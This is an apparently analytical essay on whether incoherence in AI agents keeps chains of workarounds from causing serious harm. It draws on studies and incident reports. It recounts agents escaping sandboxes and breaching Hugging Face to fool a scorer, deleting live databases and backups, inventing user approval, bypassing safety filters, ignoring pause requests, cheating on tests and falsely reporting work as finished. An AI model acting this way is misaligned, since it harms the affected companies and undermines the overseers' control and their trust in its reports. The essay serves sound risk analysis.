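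Models trained to reason before they answer did not have the problem. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model aim at success instead of continuing the pattern. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. They could easily do without those answers in this task because all the words were still in the context, so they could work out the total again. An office agent often can't start over in this way. For example, if it has written a wrong figure into a shared file, the figure is still there when it next opens the file.

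Other remedies helped less. When the researchers told models to recheck their totals on every turn, the Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of context sooner, and the reasoning models hardly changed. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a good deal, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on earlier ones.

Reasoning also let models do far more in one go. When Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once, those that answered directly couldn't handle more than about six. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add up the values of 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could manage 432.

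More realistic tasks show some evidence of self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) looked like self-conditioning. They warned that it is often a matter of opinion whether a step in these tasks is correct. An agent may also repeat a mistake just because it faces the same problem with the same limited knowledge.

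Self-conditioning on errors would cut short chains of workarounds, since an agent that keeps getting worse will eventually fail at a step. But most agents now reason before they act, so if the result for the Qwen3 models holds more widely, this brake is already much weaker.

The same tendency could also lengthen a chain. A successful workaround isn't an error as far as the task is concerned. By the fourth row of the office agent's table, the record contains three obstacles that the agent got around, and a model that continues patterns may well continue this one. Sinha and colleagues studied wrong sums, so their experiment doesn't test this, and the fix they found might work here too. Still, the possibility is a reason to doubt that a model's imitation of its own past actions always acts as a brake.

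### Rules that fade or disappear

Users usually give their instructions at the start of a run. After a few hundred tool calls, those instructions are a tiny part of the agent's context. If agents forgot all their instructions at the same rate, one that was writing a report would forget the report at about the same time as the rules for publishing it, and the chain of actions would stop.

Agents seem to lose track of prohibitions faster than instructions to do something. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* covers 4,416 trials with 12 models. Compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with instructions to do something stayed at 100%. The proposed explanation is that following an instruction to do something leaves a trace in the agent's context, while obeying a prohibition leaves nothing to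 remind the agent of it. For example, if an agent must end each message with a reference number, every earlier message contains one, and the agent continues the pattern.

An agent can also lose a rule all at once. When a run outgrows the amount of text a model can take in, the agent's software usually has a model replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Boyu Wang (2026), writing for the software company TrueFoundry, describes an example from a June 2026 paper, *Governance Decay*. An agent is told never to email a contract outside the organization, and for dozens of turns it refuses to. After compaction, the summary covers the task's progress but omits the rule, and the agent sends the contract the next time someone asks. *The Summarizer That Quietly Deletes Your Agent's Safety Rules* (2026), an AI-made audio explainer of the same paper, reports that agents never broke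 the rule in trials where it was in full view. After compaction, they broke it in 30% of trials on average across seven model families, and in up to 59% for the worst.

This mechanism lengthens dangerous chains of actions. In the office example, the agent will probably forget "don't use other people's accounts" before it forgets "publish the report by this evening", because the first is a ban and the second is an instruction to do something. A summary designed to keep the work going will tend to preserve what the agent needs to continue the chain, such as which login worked and what still blocks the report.

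Agents sometimes lose positive requirements too. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) gives examples in which a model built most of a software feature but dropped a required constraint, often a subtle one. After reinforcement learning, it implemented the whole specification. The examples come from tasks that the model failed before training and passed afterward, so they don't show how common the improvement is. The training tasks had requirements that a grader could check. Such training gives a model little reason to remember a ban that no grader checks, and could even teach it to ignore the ban if that is the quicker way to pass.

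A complete reset, which removes the whole conversation, is more likely to break a chain because the agent loses the task too, but what the agent does next is hard to predict. *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) quotes an October 2026 OpenAI report about one of the company's own agents. After a reset mid-task, the agent took up an unrelated and malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorized recipient to an outgoing message, but never ran them. Zava recommends that the software reload both the task and its limits before the agent can use a tool again. That would be sensible, but it would also restart a chain that the reset had broken, unless the limits rule out the next workaround.

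### Subgoals that outlast their purpose

An agent on a long task has to take up subgoals, such as getting more computing power to finish a report. Drift can begin when it keeps pursuing a subgoal after the reason for it has gone. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Technical Report* with four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each model managed an investment fund in a simulated stock market, buying and selling shares every quarter. Its instructions gave it a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund.

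The researchers sorted the shares into those that served the assigned goal and those that served a competing one, such as profit. They first ran the agent without any pressure, to see what share of its budget it put into the right group. If that share is $\phi_b$, and the share in the test run is $\phi_e$, the drift score is

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

An agent that put 80% of its budget into the right shares without pressure and 60% in the test would score 0.2.

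In one experiment, an agent had a goal of either low emissions or profit. Over 30 quarters, news stories and emails from colleagues and investors nudged it towards the other goal without ever telling it to change. When the instructions simply stated the goal, all four models drifted from it, with drift scores of 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. The models therefore weren't just reverting to profit-seeking. Every model drifted significantly less when instructed to treat its assigned goal as its only one and ignore the other completely.

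Another experiment, closer to the problem of subgoals, gave the agent a temporary goal. For example, it had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to its original goal of low emissions and sell the polluting shares it had bought. A second score measured how much of the fund was still in the wrong shares at the end, compared with the run without pressure. All the models drifted more after spending longer on the temporary goal, though some drifted much more than others. With additional support software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest version. Arike and colleagues also found that drift was correlated with a tendency to follow patterns, which grew as the context got longer. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the agent was repeating purchases that had once been correct.

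These models are old, and the strongest drift came with constant pressure from other people, so the scores are a poor guide to how a current agent would behave without that pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up that draws on the same code, also concludes that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals.

The experiments matter for the brake argument because the agents that drifted from their goal did not derail and stayed coherent within the run. A fund manager agent that keeps buying profitable, polluting shares no longer pursues its client's aim, but it still checks prices, places orders and spends its budget.

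Something similar could happen in the fifth row of the office example, where the agent makes itself an administrator to clear space on the web server. Suppose it then forgets about the report and keeps the subgoal of looking after the server. It may do that well, and it will still meet obstacles, such as the security monitor in the sixth row, with the skill and access to get past them. It will also no longer stop when the report is online, because a server always needs more looking after. Such drift can leave a chain running or make it longer. It breaks the chain only if the new subgoal happens to meet no obstacles, or if the agent drifts so often that it makes no progress on any subgoal.

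### Sessions that never reset

Most tests give the agent a fresh start for each task, whereas an agent in an office may keep the same conversation, notes and files for weeks. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) describes *No Reset*, a late-2026 paper in which Froger and colleagues turned two existing tests into sequences of tasks, with everything carried over from one task to the next. The tests were SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, and GAIA2, which *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes as a test of digital assistants that work with email, calendars, messages and shopping while new events keep arriving. Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable as history, files and earlier errors built up. Voss gives no figures for the drop.

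Froger and colleagues also trained agents on whole sequences of tasks, so that they could learn how their earlier actions limit their later ones. According to Voss, this made the agents more reliable in continuous use, and the benefit carried over to kinds of task they had not been trained on. If so, the weakness comes at least partly from how developers have trained agents so far.

Experience carried over from an earlier task can help or harm an agent, depending on whether it is still true. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents succeeded only 3–10% of the time without experience from an earlier task. When that experience was out of date, their success rate dropped by 53 percentage points if the earlier task was still in the conversation, and by 20 to 30 points if they had kept the experience as notes or a reusable script. Agents with notes checked the documentation more often (24–34% of the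 time, against 2%), which may be why their success rate dropped less. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), all five agents made faster progress on average through series of research tasks when they kept their earlier state, mainly because they reached a first valid solution sooner. Their final results weren't consistently better.

Resetting an agent also has mixed effects. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long data analyses. Late in a task, they took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request than at the start and did less checking, so early errors could go unnoticed. Resetting the agent's working environment partway through helped in tasks where the agent had been doing badly and hurt in tasks where it had been doing well. A user who resets only failing runs would therefore get more finished work and, where the work involves workarounds, probably more finished chains.

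Outdated experience carried over from an earlier task could break a workaround chain, as when an agent keeps trying a colleague's old password. Access that still works helps the chain continue. If the office agent has noted that it has a permanent account and control of the records system, its next task can begin where the eighth row ended. The agent can then build the chain over several days instead of in one long run, taking the first few steps for the report and the rest for some other errand.

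Developers are already moving towards agents that run with no set end time. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) relays a Wired report that OpenAI was testing a mode for its programming agent Codex in which the agent would keep working until the user puts it "to sleep" and create follow-up tasks for itself across sessions. Such an agent can drift into subgoals that no user gave it, and no deadline would stop it.

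## Whether danger needs a long chain, and whether broken runs are harmless

Premise 1 of the brake argument, that serious harm from workarounds takes a long chain, is true for some kinds of harm but not others. An agent with permission to delete a database can destroy it with one mistaken command. A short chain can also be enough, if one or two workarounds lead the agent to something it wasn't supposed to touch and it makes an ordinary mistake there. By contrast, the lasting gain of access at the end of the office agent's table takes many links.

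Incoherence does little to stop an agent from causing harm with a single command. If each step works 70% of the time, an agent completes a two-step chain in 49% of runs and an eight-step chain in about 6%. Incoherence therefore mainly hinders agents from gaining lasting access, which takes many steps, and agents have already done a good deal of damage in fewer.

### Agents that destroyed data

In April 2026, a programming agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped the database of a startup called PocketOS in nine seconds and then apologized (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*). The agent ran on one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. According to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), a post on a site for programmers, the agent was working on a routine task when it found a credential in the company's code. It used the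 credential to reach the live database, then deleted the database and the backups.

That makes three steps, and only the use of the credential was a workaround. Getting into the database took some competence. Deleting it was probably not part of a routine task, so confusion probably explains that last step better than competence does.

Two later cases look like confusion from the start. In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test system and destroyed the database. Backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report whose title quotes the model's admission of fault. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* covers a September case in which Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. That is more than 400 files a second,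 too fast for anyone to step in partway. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to a kind of Windows folder that points to another folder. An agent that doesn't recognize a junction may empty a different folder from the one it meant to clear.

These accounts are second-hand, and none establishes what the agent was trying to do. But if losing a company's live data and its backups counts as serious harm, premise 1 is false, because a single workaround was enough to cause that loss at PocketOS. Incoherence also seems to have caused these losses, since an agent that had kept track of which system it was working on would not have wiped the live one.

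Defenders of the brake argument could narrow premise 1 to lasting gains of access. That makes the premise more plausible, but the length of the chain depends on where the agent starts. Companies often give agents more permissions than a task needs. If the office agent had started as an administrator, it would have needed only the last three links in the table. With a 70% chance of success at each link, it would complete the chain in 34% of runs instead of 6%.

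### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented long chain is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the hacking test ExploitGym, in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the main events. By 8 July, agents had found ways to reach the internet and to leave each other messages. On 10 July, one found exposed Hugging Face credentials online. The next day, agents extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers and then ran their own commands there. By 12 July, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers and had collected many more credentials. The chain had about six links over four days, and most of the links depended on earlier ones.

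An outside team spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents did and why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They mostly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, but they often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help. OpenAI adds that the scorer never made the check they were trying to get around, so the effort gained them no points.

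The attack's purpose was therefore muddled, but the agents carried out the individual steps very competently. OpenAI writes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Agents interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to pause, but the attack continued.

Many individual runs also ended early without breaking the chain. The agent that started the main message board was running out of computing budget, so it passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and far more budget left. The new agent then coordinated the work of hundreds of others. Some agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs, and the others learned from the results. When agents share notes like this, a chain can continue after individual runs end.

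Derailment doesn't seem to have stopped the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down. The remaining agents became less interested, partly because they had found nothing useful about the scorer, and Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. The investigators used AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts and caught those agents making errors, so some details may be wrong.

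The conditions were also unusual, because the agents were working on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards and many could not succeed honestly. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. The attack is good evidence that a long chain of actions can stay coherent, but weak evidence of how often that would happen in an office.

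### How often agents take a first workaround

Developers' own documents describe workarounds mainly as a side effect of a model trying to finish its task. Anthropic's system cards call this "overeagerness", as Redwood Research notes. In one of the two Fable 5.1 cases from Anthropic's system card, the model invented a user's approval for a deletion, and that single workaround was enough to do the damage. In the other, it saved a way past a safety filter for use in future outages. Nothing was lost that day, but later runs would have started with more freedom than Anthropic had given them.

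OpenAI reported that its agents rarely gave up on the hacking test, even when a task appeared impossible. Some turned to riskier methods as they reasoned for longer. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning effort had almost no effect on overstepping, but every task in their test had a legitimate solution. An agent that can finish a task honestly may have less reason to use extra time to look for another way. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had then reinforced it.

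The widest comparison between models comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

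Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. These figures are rough because Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

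These rates are evidence of how often agents start a chain, but they don't measure how often agents complete one. Suppose one agent takes the first workaround in 0.8% of runs and gets past each of the seven remaining obstacles 90% of the time. It completes the office chain in about 0.4% of runs. A second agent takes the first workaround in 62.8% of runs but gets past each later obstacle only half the time, so it completes the chain in about 0.5% of runs. In practice, an agent that rarely cheats would probably also hold back more often at the later obstacles, so the gap in completion rates should be wider than in this example.

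The harm from each workaround can also change while the rate of workarounds stays the same. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests of models, and it treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. The institute warned that more capable models could find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more harm when they work, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

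### What a broken chain leaves behind

The office agent example counts against premise 3, that broken chains do little harm. If the agent stops after the third row of the table, the automatic check stays off, and the next person to upload a page containing a client's private details will get no warning. If it stops after the sixth row, an agent with administrator rights is exempt from the security monitor.

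Such leftovers can be much more common than completed chains. If each link works 70% of the time, the agent switches off the check in about 34% of runs and completes the chain in about 6%, so about five broken chains leave the check off for every completed one. If each link works 30% of the time, both percentages are far lower, but about 400 broken chains leave the check off for every completed one. A stronger brake makes everything after the first few rows rarer, but it also makes half-finished chains a larger share of the remaining harm.

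How much this matters depends on whether the company reviews changed settings. A review every morning would catch most of the changes a broken run leaves behind within a day, but without reviews they stay in place until something goes wrong.

### Random slips also weaken restraint

The brake argument relies on slips and lapses to spoil harmful actions, but they can also spoil an agent's restraint, meaning its habit of staying within limits or asking first. Which effect matters more depends on what the agent normally does. Most slips will hinder an agent that would take every workaround it could find. But most current agents, in ordinary use, seem to stop and ask nearly every time they reach a folder that is closed to them, and a slip that changes this behavior will probably make them less careful.

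Restraint also has to hold every time, so lapses compound over a long run as other errors do. Suppose an agent respects a limit 99% of the time, and each occasion is independent. Over 100 occasions, the probability that it oversteps at least once is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

A single harmful action takes only one lapse, but a chain takes a lapse at every link, so brief random lapses mostly cause isolated accidents and rarely a whole chain. If the office agent had an independent 1% chance of a lapse at each row, it would lapse at all eight in one run in ten quadrillion. A lapse that lasts can lead to a whole chain, as when an agent's software drops a prohibition from its summary of the run and the prohibition no longer restrains the agent at any later obstacle. Suppose the agent loses the rules at the start of 1% of runs and then gets past each of the eight obstacles 90% of the time.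 It would complete the chain in about 0.4% of all runs, or one in 230.

An agent may also break a rule that it hasn't forgotten. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, with and without instructions not to cheat. The models cheated 33.0% of the time without instructions and 8.5% with the strictest version, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four the instructions sometimes increased cheating. When told not to search online for answers, models shifted towards a different way of cheating, much as *Nearest unblocked strategy* would predict. In the experiments on summaries, agents obeyed the rule they could see, perhaps because they had less to gain by breaking it.

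AISI's tests contain similar cases. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, and Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself.

Restraint also varied between the agents that attacked Hugging Face, although about 95% of them were copies of one model. Some saw what the others were doing and refused to take part. One kept using stolen access but decided not to delete or restart any of the company's servers. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely limited what agents did, and over 90% of those active on the board during the main phase joined in. OpenAI describes an agent that recognized it shouldn't run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. The agent continued after another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

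Much of this came from pressure by other agents, not from chance. Variation between copies still gave the company little protection, because the agents that refused did not stop the willing ones, and the attack needed only some of the agents.

### When accidents stay small

Defenders of premise 3 can reply that incoherent agents cause accidents, which are bounded, visible and unlikely to build on one another. This is partly why the "industrial accident" forecast sounds less alarming than a machine pursuing a wrong goal.

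Some evidence suggests that most accidents are small. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. An AI classifier rated 40.7% as negligible and 38.1% as minor, meaning that people could recover their losses. It rated 17.1% as significant, with a real cost to recover, and 3.4% as severe, which covers irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and they aren't a random sample. People seldom post about dull mistakes, so severe cases are probably rarer among all mistakes than in this collection, though it also leaves out mistakes that users didn't notice.

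Narrow permissions and good backups keep accidents small, whatever the agent does. The data losses at PocketOS and in the Claude Opus 5 case were bad because one agent could reach the backups and the other destroyed data that the backups didn't fully cover.

How easily people notice an accident depends on what it changes. They soon notice that a live database is missing, and in both of those cases the agent admitted what it had done. A disabled check is much harder to spot because pages still go online as before. In the collection of user reports, destructive actions outnumber unauthorized access by 622 to 237. Destruction may be more common, but it is also easier to notice.

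Agents' own reports are unreliable. Redwood Research describes agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 working on difficult tasks, that often claimed to have finished when they hadn't and seldom made their cheating clear. AI reviewers were much more likely to miss the cheating if no one had told them to look for it. In the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

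Visible failures can serve as warnings only if someone understands them. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board. The people who handled the security response in early July didn't know about the board or what it meant, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July.

The claim that accidents don't build on one another holds well for destructive accidents. If agents wipe databases at two companies, neither loss gives the next agent any new access. A deleted file may even stop a later workaround that needed it. Premise 3 is therefore most convincing for destructive mistakes in separate systems, where permissions are narrow and the agent can't reach the backups.

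Incoherence is weakest as a brake where a broken run leaves behind access or instructions that a later agent can use. Misleading reports also carry over to later agents. Redwood Research found that agents continuing a project often failed to mention an earlier agent's cheating, partly because they believed its account.

Removing what agents leave behind helps only if people also close the route that let them create it. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the internal software service that held the agents' first message board, and the rebuild happened to erase every message. By 8 July, other agents had built a new board on the same service, and they used it to plan the attack on Hugging Face.

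## Whether a few completed chains suffice when runs are very many

Premise 4 of the brake argument is that too few chains run to the end to matter. But even if an agent completes a chain very rarely, there may be many completed chains, because people start so many runs. Suppose each run that starts a chain completes it with probability $p$, and the runs don't affect each other. One run falls short with probability $1-p$, and all $N$ runs fall short with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

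$$P(\text{at least one completion}) = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each of $N$ runs has a chance $p$ of completing the chain, the average number of completions is $Np$. If the office agent has a 30% chance of completing each of its eight links and cannot retry, its $p$ is about 0.000066, or one in 15,000.

| Runs that start the chain | Chance of at least one completion | Average number of completions |
|---|---|---|
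| 100 | 0.7% | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 6% | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 48% | 0.7 |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 66 |

A company that sees a hundred such runs a year is unlikely to see a completed chain, but a developer whose customers start a million runs a year with the same unreliable agent should expect dozens.

The totals are very sensitive to the chance of completing each link. If it falls from 30% to 20%, a million runs produce fewer than three completed chains, and if it rises to 40%, they produce about 655. A slightly stronger brake can therefore offset a large increase in the number of runs, while a slightly weaker one can add as many completed chains as a large increase in runs would.

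### How many runs start a chain

$N$ includes only runs in which the agent tries a workaround at the first obstacle and the other seven still lie ahead. Most runs involve no such series of obstacles, and nobody seems to have counted the ones that do.

Total use is better documented. According to Rojas (2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*), agents drafted 110 million pull requests (proposed changes to software) on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026. That was more than 40% of all pull requests that month and about six times the number agents drafted in March. The figures come from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), and include only agents that GitHub could detect, so the true number is higher.

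Pull requests are only a rough stand-in for runs, since an agent may open several in one run and an office agent may never use GitHub at all. If we treat each one as a run anyway, the result depends heavily on what share of runs start a chain like the office agent's, which we don't know. If one run in a million did, the chance that at least one chain was completed in a given month would be 0.7%. If one in 10,000 did, there would be 11,000 chains a month and a 51% chance that at least one was completed. If one in a hundred did, about 72 chains would be completed every month. Evidence on how often agents take a first workaround doesn't settle which rate is right, because it doesn't cover what lay beyond the first obstacle.

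Rojas points out that people still review agents' pull requests before accepting them. This should catch a lot of bad code. It is less useful for catching workarounds, because a reviewer sees the proposed change but not how the agent produced it. If an agent used a colleague's login to find a figure, the finished page would look the same as if it had asked.

Agent use is also growing fast. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Longer tasks leave more room for a series of obstacles, so the number of chains could grow faster than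 the number of runs.

Growth inside OpenAI has been even faster. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures use by the company's researchers at the prices outside customers pay, which is only a rough guide to the number of runs. If the number of chains agents start rises sixfold in half a year, as agents' pull requests did, $p$ has to fall to a sixth of its value to keep the number of completions level, but improvements in reliability would raise $p$.

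### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compares two measures that people use to test agents over repeated attempts: pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. An employer judges a worker mainly by pass^k. An agent that handles an invoice correctly 90% of the time gets through 20 invoices without a mistake only 12% of the time, and the employer will probably stop using it. For a rare danger, pass@k is the right measure. An agent that does something harmful in 10% of runs has an 88% chance of doing it at least once in 20 runs.

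In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted every task 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.70% of single attempts. It completed only 10.93% of the tasks on all 20 attempts, so few managers would rely on it for this work. But it completed 89.35% of them at least once, and that is the relevant figure for anyone who wants to know what the model might do if given 20 attempts.

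These results also show that the formula can go wrong when the chance of success varies between tasks. Qwen3.8-27B completed some tasks on all 20 attempts and about 11% of tasks on none. If it had the same 51.7% chance on every task, it would complete practically every task at least once, and only about two tasks in a million on all 20 attempts.

Companies will differ in the same way. If each run takes place at a different company, picked at random, the average $p$ gives the correct chance of at least one completion. If the same few companies start run after run, the average overstates that chance, because many of those runs take place at companies where the agent is unlikely to succeed.

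Testing is a poor way to rule out a rare chain. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that when no attempt succeeds, the usual estimate of pass@k is zero for every $k$, even though the true chance may not be zero. A developer who tested the office agent 1,000 times would have a 94% chance of seeing no completed chain. At 95% confidence, 1,000 runs without a completed chain are compatible with a completion rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 completions in a million runs. The developer would need about 46,000 test runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one completion.

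### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, looked for a way to forecast rare outputs without testing on that scale. They studied single answers, not long runs. For each query, they estimated the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if the model refuses every time they look. If query $i$ has probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one harmful answer to $n$ queries is

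$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which is the earlier formula with a separate $p$ for each query. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a small test is unlikely to include them.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability grows with the number of queries in a fairly regular way. Suppose that the worst of 10 queries produces a harmful answer once in 100 million attempts, and the worst of 100 does so once in a million. The number of zeros has dropped by a quarter, from eight to six. If it drops by a quarter again with every tenfold increase, the worst of 1,000 queries produces a harmful answer about once in 32,000 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 340. In symbols, the researchers turned each probability into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

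$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b.$$

Here $1/n$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$. They then extended the line to numbers of queries far beyond the test.

In most of the experiments, the researchers asked Claude models from 2024 for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous kind of error, and a simpler method based on a bell curve produced them 72% of the time. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer, which could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300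 for the simpler method.

Another experiment came closer to what agents do. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in sales, medicine and other fields, and gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option meant, for example, gaining power or avoiding being shut down. Their forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where the model had always favoured the harmless option in the test, the average error was 0.14.

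A developer could try something similar for workaround chains by measuring each link separately at many test companies, multiplying the results to get a $p$ for each company, and extending the line. Nobody has shown that this would work. Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and they assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries, whereas people keep giving agents new kinds of work. An error of a factor of 20 would also turn a forecast of 66 completions into anything from 3 to 1,300, though that is still much more useful than an estimate of zero.

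### Whether separate completions add up

Premise 4 allows for some completed chains, as long as they are too few to matter. A defender can accept the arithmetic and reply that 66 completions in a million runs are 66 separate accidents. One agent was trying to publish a report, another to book a flight and a third to fix a spreadsheet. Each ends up with an account that controls one company's records, but none has any use for the others' accounts.

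Sohl-Dickstein similarly argued, in his 2026 reply to critics of the hot mess paper, that a goal nobody had trained a model to pursue would probably differ between copies. Hägele and colleagues call the scatter of errors on long tasks their most robust finding, which gives his argument some support. If he is right, a disaster that needs thousands of agents to work together doesn't become likely just because thousands of agents have each completed a chain. The many-runs reply is still a good argument that serious accidents will happen at individual companies, but a weak argument that they will combine into something larger.

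Varied behaviour doesn't prove that aims vary, though. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* pointed out that the best strategy in many games is partly random. A perfect player of such a game would look very inconsistent from game to game but still want to win every time. Copies of an agent might likewise use different logins at different companies, all with the aim of getting past the folder.

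Agents with different tasks can also end up with the same goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had separate hacking tasks but mostly aimed to fool the same scorer, and their message board let them combine their efforts. Office agents at different companies usually have no such channel, so Sohl-Dickstein's point applies more strongly to them than to the agents in that test.

The defender can add that a single completion may do limited harm. In the last row of the office table, the company is in a dangerous position but loses its records only if something else then goes wrong. If that has a 2% chance of happening each month, about one of the 66 companies with a completed chain will lose its records in the first month. If nobody finds the accounts, about 14 will have lost them within a year.

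That is bad for those companies but bearable for everyone else, unless one of the companies is a hospital group or hosts other companies' data. The harm from a completed chain depends on what the agent can access, and that access is likely to grow. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* notes that people now give AI systems limited access and check their work where mistakes would be serious. It expects people to let more capable systems work autonomously, at massive scale and with much more access, because that will be so productive. The essay is mainly about AIs that deliberately work against their developers, but this point applies equally to accidents. Both the number of runs and the harm from each completed chain would then rise.

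The hot mess researchers wrote in their original blog post, as quoted in the critical essay, that "Incoherent AI isn't safe AI" and that industrial accidents can do serious harm. One reader who had long expected AI failures to look like accidents thought that existing safety engineering methods could reduce them. This may be the best reason for optimism about premise 4, since industries have made many kinds of accident rarer by investigating early ones. But that approach depends on whether the early failures are visible and come before the worst ones.

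### How much warning failures give

Most runs that start a chain break off, and some of the broken ones will attract attention. Suppose that a run completes the chain undetected with probability $p$, that somebody catches it with probability $c$, and that otherwise nothing notable happens. We can ignore the uneventful runs, because they don't affect which of the other two comes first. The chance that a completion comes before the first catch is therefore

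$$\frac{p}{p+c}.$$

With $c$ at 1%, the office agent without retries has about a 0.7% chance of completing a chain before the first catch. There would be about 150 catches for every completed chain, so people would have plenty of time to react. If the agent can make five independent tries at each link, $p$ rises to 23% and a completion comes first about 96% of the time.

| | Caught in 0.1% of runs | Caught in 1% | Caught in 10% |
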